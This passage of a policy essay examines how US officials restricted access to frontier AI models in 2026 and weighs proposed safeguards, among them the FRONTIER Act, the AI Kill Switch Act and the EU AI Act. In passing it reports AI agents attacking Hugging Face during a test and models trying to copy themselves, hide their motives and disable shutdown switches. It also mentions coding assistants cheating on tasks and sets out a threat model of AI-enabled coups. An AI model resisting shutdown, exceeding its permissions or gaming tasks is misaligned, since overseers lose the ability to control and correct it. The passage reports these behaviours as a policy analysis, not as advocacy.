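Now suppose attackers get an equally good model on day 10, perhaps from a foreign developer. The partners have repaired only 100 systems by then, so about 93% are still exposed. The developer can keep to its plan or give everyone the model at once:

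| Exposed systems | When attackers get the model | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate public release | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Head start works as planned | 1,200 | 700 |
| Attackers catch up on day 10, and the developer keeps the list closed | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Attackers catch up on day 10, and the developer opens access at once | 1,400 | 900 |

If the developer keeps the list closed after attackers catch up, the owners of 900 systems are left waiting for a tool that their attackers already have. Within a week, the head start becomes worse than an immediate release would have been. Opening access would also give the model to attackers who don't have it yet, so the developer might reasonably wait a little if only one small group has caught up. But a fixed 30-day period is a mistake if nobody checks whether attackers still lack the tool.

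The choice of partners can matter as much as the length of the head start. If a partner wrote the software on 300 of the outside systems, and the owners of those systems installed its fixes before the release, only 900 systems (60%) would still be exposed. This is a good reason to choose companies that supply software to many others, as Anthropic did in June.

### Organisations left off the list

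A partner's fix can increase the danger to outsiders. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the update. A small hospital with one overworked technician will usually install it later than a bank.

So far the evidence for this danger comes from numbers rather than known attacks. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Gold Eagle is supposed to pass warnings and fixes on to others, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the programme's announcement did not identify which critical infrastructure operators would see the findings. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller,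 2026) reports that some experts considered the government's promises overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

Developers can help outsiders without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. The service therefore carries much less risk of misuse, and it could reach far more defenders than Glasswing. In August, however, it was open only to businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which few rural hospitals are likely to have. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of free model use for people who secure open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

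### Commercial and political favours

Early access can also help a company beat its competitors. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. They could learn what Mythos Preview was good at months before smaller competitors. In August, Anthropic announced it was working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. RUSI thinks being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable in itself.

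The GPT-5.6 preview shows how a security restriction can give some companies a commercial advantage. Officials were worried about hacking, but the model was also OpenAI's best at programming and long professional tasks. About 20 customers could use it for this work while their competitors waited. Thirteen days is probably too short to change an industry, but a similar six-month restriction might. Anthropic has since avoided most of this problem by keeping its split between Mythos and Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2, while everyone else can use the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5.2.

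Officials who choose the partners can also reward political friends. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* warned that a company might need to side with the administration to get early access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who complained that appointees were choosing companies with "No law. No process. No oversight."

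Neither produced a case in which officials chose or rejected a partner for political reasons. The usual check is to compare the list of partners with campaign donations and public criticism of the president, but the list is secret. The power to choose partners can also have an effect even if officials never reject anyone. A company that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason not to criticize the government publicly, particularly after Trump ordered agencies to drop a supplier he called "woke".

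### Allies

Glasswing's June expansion included partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and in other friendly countries such as France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. Ten days later the export-control order stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing partners kept access to it. But Techzine reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join the programme and then learned that it could no longer have access. It is hard to see how this made Americans safer. ENISA works on defence, and European companies run some of the same software as American banks and hospitals, so a flaw that ENISA failed to find could hurt people in both places.

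An ally that suddenly loses access to a model has a reason to want one that the US government can't switch off. It can build its own, and a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It can also use an open model, which keeps working whatever the developer's government decides. Many of the best open models are Chinese. RUSI mentions that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

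This argument is plausible, but the evidence that American restrictions caused the change is weak. Chile's president announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February 2026, four months before the export-control order. Axios reported a surge in the use of open Chinese models in June, but linked it to companies' efforts to cut costs. Restrictions more likely strengthened a trend that price and national pride had already started. They may still influence the largest decisions, since a government choosing a model for its hospitals or army will worry more about losing access than a start-up looking for a cheap chatbot will.

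### A few officials with unmatched capability

The dangers described so far concern people without access. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought considered what the people with access might do. They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match. Selective access bears mainly on the last of these, and the argument can be set out as follows:

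1. To seize power in a modern state, a leader has needed help from many people, and enough refusals could stop the attempt.
2. AI that is better than people at hacking, persuasion, planning and designing weapons could do much of this work without refusing.
3. If only a few people can use such AI, nobody else has an equally good tool for detecting or resisting what they do.
4. Those few people could therefore increase their power until they were able to stage a coup.

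The first premise is well supported, since many coups have collapsed when soldiers would not follow orders. The second premise is about AI more capable than the models of 2026, which surpass earlier models most clearly in hacking. This premise also assumes that the model would obey, which depends on how the developer trained it. Claude's tendency to refuse some tasks annoyed the Pentagon, but that tendency would be useful against an attempted coup.

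The third premise is not true today. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June, and competitors were at most months behind. Access this broad is good protection against a coup. The danger would be greater if the best model were much stronger than the next best and only one agency or one developer's managers could use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", so the first condition could be met fairly soon.

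Access can become this narrow without anyone planning a coup. Leicht expects officials who see each model first to raise occasional concerns and ask for a few more days of tests, until delay becomes normal. He also thinks a government could preserve its lead by using the best AI to monitor chips and competing developers. A later official with worse intentions would then inherit this arrangement.

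People who favour limits can fairly answer that unrestricted access has its own dangers, because a model that can help officials seize power can also help a terrorist. But the coup argument requires only that several independent institutions have the strongest models, including some that the president cannot dismiss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable systems among multiple stakeholders for this reason.

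### Altman's objection

Altman, who has long warned against keeping AI in a few hands, said in February 2026 that concentrating all of its power in one company or country would be "disastrously bad", even for the sake of safety, according to PTI's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization & Power Concerns*. Four months later, he told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6, The Information reported. This was not his preferred long-term approach, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI was firmer in public, saying that government control of access should not become "the long-term default". It also said that the process "keeps the best tools from users, developers" and others, as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

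Altman sounded much happier once the government had let OpenAI release the model. On 9 July he said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, and that government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In September he called the review of Astra, OpenAI's next model, a "productive process". He told Axios that the review was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

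These statements are consistent if Altman objects to officials choosing his customers but not to them testing his models. He can hardly object to selective access, since OpenAI runs restricted programmes for security work. He also has a commercial interest in choosing his own customers, but his objection could still be right.

Others had broader objections to the limits. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that AI had progressed quickly because developers kept overtaking each other. The former White House adviser David Sacks, who had defended the export-control order, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The limits might slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones.

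The best reply is that the government knows things about customers that a developer does not. A company that looks like an ordinary security firm may be working for a foreign intelligence service, and only the government may have the evidence to show it. Developers also earn money from each customer they accept, which is a reason not to let them decide alone. Leicht dislikes where the restrictions are heading but thinks the officials' main worries are fair, since a wider release gives more people a chance to get around the safeguards or distill the model. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, told Axios that government involvement was "super important", provided officials balanced safety against broad access.

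This reply justifies letting officials object to a particular customer, but not requiring their approval for every customer, because they will have no secret information about most of them. An objection would also be easier for a judge to review, since officials would have to name the company they distrusted and could show the judge their evidence in private. When a company is still waiting for approval, there may be no decision to review.

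## Safeguards that have been proposed

Most of the disputes of 2026 began when officials used a power that Congress had created for another purpose, or had no legal power and made a request instead. The proposed safeguards would mostly establish in advance who may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long, and who would review the decision. Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals by early December 2026.

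### A statute that grants and limits the power

Officials need a law that lets them stop a dangerous model, and developers need that law to set limits on the power. Such a law mainly helps ensure that state action meets the test of legal authority. The most detailed attempt is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

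The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The procedure has four steps:

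1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too close for that.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, show the developer the information behind the order, and prove that the evidence is adequate.
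3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings and reasons, which lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, but must lift it early if the danger has passed.

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. One objection is that a president who wanted to punish a developer would welcome this power. But without this limited power, the government can improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it took two models offline with a letter that gave no facts and no end date.

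That clause applies only when officials give imminent catastrophic risk as a substantial reason, which leaves a large gap. The June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same and continue to use export-control law. The Center for American Progress wants safeguards to apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the gap.

Section 8 also does little to ensure equal treatment. It does not require the secretary to check whether a competitor's model poses the same risk, so an order could stop one developer while others kept selling models with the same capability.

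Some critics think the bill restrains officials too much. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Developers would have to report some incidents that had harmed nobody, such as the theft of a model's weights, but the secretary could issue an emergency order only if there were a risk of catastrophe. A high threshold is reasonable for a power to shut down a company's main product. Smaller dangers call for milder measures, such as a required repair, and Congress could add those without lowering that threshold.

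### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had disclosed that week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a supporter argued that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a powerful system when it gets out of control.

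Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut a system down. The requirement would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take "proportionate" action, up to a complete shutdown.

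This bill is better than the FRONTIER Act on proportion, at least on paper, because it uses the word and asks officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or disabling one ability. It is worse on evidence. One justification for an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could include a coding assistant that cheats on a customer's task, and officials who disliked a company could probably find an example. Yet the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill did not cover the most serious incident of the year.

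Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models can resist being switched off. They have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch. This is a good reason to build and test the switch before an emergency, as the bill requires. But the switch cannot help with open models once people have downloaded them.

Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

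LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Both it and the AI Kill Switch Act will expire when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities should be more interested in regulating AI, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor quoted in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

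### Time limits

A deadline helps keep restrictions proportionate, because even a sensible restriction becomes excessive once the danger has passed. It also helps with reasons and review, since officials must justify a restriction again to extend it. The FRONTIER Act has deadlines, while orders under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no end date.

Officials can object that a danger may outlast an order, and that a developer might wait for the order to expire instead of fixing its model. Allowing renewals addresses both objections, provided each renewal requires a new finding. The FRONTIER Act includes that requirement but does not limit the number of renewals. With one provisional order, one final order and three renewals, the secretary could keep a model off the market for 405 days. Frontier models often have successors within six months, so a restriction that long would amount to a permanent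 ban.

One way to fix this is to make each renewal harder to get than the last. For example, the secretary could issue the first 90-day order alone, but would need a judge's approval for the second and a vote of Congress for the third.

### Published criteria and independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the review of new models under Executive Order 14409. These changes would mainly protect the tests of evidence and equal treatment.

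One proposed change is for outsiders with security clearances to check the classified benchmark. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work for federal agencies under long-term agreements. Federal officials would still make the final decision, but reviewers outside the NSA could catch its mistakes. The other change is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified, and a reporter could ask why a company that plainly didn't qualify had received a model.

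Another assessor would add time and cost. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also notes that they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the Pentagon, which would be a problem if the Pentagon were in a dispute with the developer. The government could reduce this problem by including some of the national laboratories sponsored by the Energy Department.

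Publishing the criteria for partners could also help a foreign intelligence service design a front company that meets them. But a government can publish what kinds of organisation are eligible without revealing how officials investigate applicants, just as it can publish the rules for security clearances and keep the background checks confidential.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

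Verifiers who depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The bill's main safeguard is that a verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned about the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would also report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

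Either kind of assessor needs good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar plan from OpenAI for listing obligations without their prerequisites. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments, which is a short time given how new the science is.

The bill would also stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for developers on catastrophic risks. One national rule would be simpler for developers, but state laws offer protection if federal officials enforce federal law badly or selectively. The bill keeps a little of that protection by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue for some penalties.

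### Court review and secret evidence

Judicial review directly supports the sixth test and helps enforce the others. The FRONTIER Act allows it, but courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law or the secretary's authority under it was unconstitutional. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and under section 8 an identical shutdown could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. A developer that suspected retaliation would have to take its case to a hearing officer chosen by the secretary who had issued the order.

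The AI Kill Switch Act is better in this respect. A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days.

A judge can review an order while it stays in force, so Congress could let developers go to court immediately but allow a suspension only if the government had failed to produce any credible evidence of danger. This would protect developers from orders issued without credible evidence. It would also guard against hasty rulings, which supporters of the FRONTIER Act's delay can argue might let a catastrophe happen if a judge wrongly lifted an order in its first week.

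Neither bill provides for closed hearings. The FRONTIER Act entitles a developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied", so when the best evidence comes from a spy, the secretary would have to reveal it or do without it. American judges already read classified evidence in private in some cases, and Congress could write that procedure into the bill.

In a closed hearing, a company cannot respond to evidence it is not allowed to see. British courts partly address this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. These lawyers generally cannot discuss the evidence with their clients, so they may miss an innocent explanation that a client would have spotted. American developers could often do better, because some have staff with clearances.

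### Notice to Congress and a power to override

Congress can notice a pattern that a judge hearing one case would miss, such as a series of orders that all help the same company. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would send each order to four congressional committees within three days and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

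The Center for American Progress would go further and consider letting Congress override a restriction. Such a power would be hard to design because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Anything with the force of law must go to the president for signature, and the president can veto it. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

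Congress can avoid this problem by reversing the default in statute, so that any restriction ends after, for example, 60 days unless Congress passes a law extending it. Britain took a similar approach with its order against Bank Mellat.

Letting restrictions expire unless Congress votes to keep them would make some good restrictions depend on a legislature that often struggles to pass bills. A minority could let a necessary order expire by delaying the vote. Congress could limit that danger by guaranteeing a vote within a fixed time, as it already does for some trade agreements. The vote would still come too late to help a developer in the first weeks of an order, so this safeguard would have to supplement court review rather than replace it.

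### Protecting suppliers from retaliation

Neither bill's emergency powers concern procurement, so neither bill would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Federal law already protects a contractor's employees if their employer punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. When the agency itself retaliates against a company, the company has less protection, and its main remedy is a constitutional lawsuit like Anthropic's.

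The Anthropic case suggests several changes to the supply-chain laws. Congress could adopt Judge Henderson's reading of the 2018 act, under which a supplier is a risk only if there is evidence of deception or subversion. It could prohibit officials from treating public criticism, or an open refusal of a contract term, as evidence of either. It could also require someone outside the contract negotiations to write the risk assessment, and limit any exclusion to work the government is paying for. These changes would do more than any other proposal in this section to keep the government's purpose honest, and would also help keep its actions proportionate.

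The Pentagon would object that it needs to drop unreliable suppliers quickly, but these changes would leave it free to stop buying from them. The changes would apply only when it wanted to tell others that a supplier was dangerous or stop them from dealing with it. The Pentagon would also object that every company that lost a contract would claim retaliation. But a company would still have to produce some evidence of a bad motive before the government had to justify itself, which should discourage weak claims.

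### Legal limits on surveillance and weapons

If Congress set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted in its contract, the contract term allowing any lawful use would be much less worrying, and a developer could accept it without relying on the goodwill of whoever ran the Pentagon. This safeguard mainly protects legal authority. It would apply to the government's use of AI, while most of the other safeguards apply to its treatment of AI companies.

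On surveillance, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. For weapons, the main limit is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A statute would be more secure, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive without congressional approval.

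Congress could require an autonomous weapon to pass specified reliability tests, let the president waive the requirement in wartime with notice to Congress, and make the law expire after a few years. Many officials will object that America's enemies accept no such limits, and that a statute written in 2027 may look foolish by 2030. Those are good reasons to choose a flexible, temporary law over a permanent ban on a whole technology. A statute would also address the Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic, that a private company should not decide how the country fights, because elected legislators would set the limits and apply them to every supplier.

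The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve the government's most important uses of AI, roughly as the Senate approves senior appointments. The proposal responds to a concern, shared by researchers who warn of AI-enabled coups, that AI could remove the restraint that soldiers and civil servants place on a president. The Senate confirms appointees slowly and often along party lines, so this approach would work only for a short list of major systems. Some delay seems worth accepting for systems of that kind, such as one that could direct weapons across a whole theatre of war.

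The 2026 bills mostly do not address government overreach. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would protect the public from developers but do little about a government that misused AI within the law.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge of capture

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a set of principles for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an early outline. As Stanton describes them, the principles are:

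- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each developer, with roughly the access of an employee.
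- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast abilities advanced across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

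The power to block a model is the part of Amodei's plan that matters most for overreach. He wants a well-defined process for using it, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and Anthropic had good reason to ask for this after June. But the principle does not specify how long a block could last or who would review it, and "unacceptable" risk is a much vaguer standard than the FRONTIER Act's. As written, the plan would help with legal authority and evidence but leave most of the other tests to whoever drafts the bill.

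Amodei also heads a company with a stake in the outcome. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A rule that slowed everyone equally might keep the leader in front. But the waiting period could instead give competitors time to catch up, because it would affect the developer with the strongest model first.

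A confidential draft bill from Anthropic is a better guide to the company's interests than the essay. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A tight limit on officials can protect the public from abuse and save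 developers money, so the same clause may be both good policy and self-serving.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, was that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also argued that it would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

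His argument about fixed costs is sound, but a law can deal with it by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act limits independent verification to developers with billions in revenue. When a company modifies a model, however, the Act counts the computing power used to train the original, so a small business that customised a very large open model might have to publish a report on its risks. Congress could correct this flaw in the Act's definitions with one sentence, and could also decide that some customised models are dangerous enough to warrant a report. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models.

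Sacks would rather rely on product liability, meaning that people harmed by a model could sue its developer. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has chosen strict liability rules, which take effect on 9 December. Liability gives officials no power to single out a company they dislike, and it encourages developers to be careful without anyone having to write a technical standard. But because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, liability works better alongside an emergency power than in place of one.

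### Europe's published powers

The European Union has put into law much of what American officials obtain through agreements and requests. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to hand over documents and information about a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through the developer's interface, or access to the model's source code.

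Each demand from the European Commission must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. A demand for access must also give reasons. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them. These powers became enforceable in August 2026.

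The AI Act does well on legal authority, equal treatment, and requiring reasons that can be reviewed. A developer knows what officials may ask for, and the same rules apply to French and American companies. Critics can fairly say that most of the strongest models are American, so the Commission could still use neutral rules against American companies in a trade dispute. A published procedure cannot rule that out, but it gives the developer a written demand that it can compare with those its competitors received and challenge in court.

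However, the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. EU countries wanted this exemption because the EU's treaties leave national security to them. A model also sold to the public stays covered, but the Act would not determine whether an army could use it to track citizens or choose targets. The EU has regulated how officials inspect AI companies, but it leaves disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon to each country's own law.

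### Where the gaps are

Of the six tests in the table, honest purpose and equal treatment get the least protection from the safeguards, partly because a statute that requires officials to give reasons cannot make those reasons sincere. A simple addition to either American bill would help with both. Before restricting a model, officials would have to list other models with the same ability and explain why they were not restricting those too.

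| Safeguard | Legal authority | Evidence of a threat | Honest purpose | Proportion | Equal treatment | Reasons with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Yes, but officials could still use other laws | Yes | Little | Partly | No | Partly, because courts come in late |
| AI Kill Switch Act orders | Yes | Partly, because the triggers are broad | No | Partly, because orders never expire | No | Partly |
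| Time limits with new findings | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Published criteria | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Independent assessors | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Prompt court review, with closed hearings | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Notice to Congress and approval of extensions | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
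| Protection from retaliation in procurement | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Legal limits on surveillance and weapons | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes, among suppliers | No |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | Yes | No | Not specified | Partly | Promised but not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes, outside national security | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
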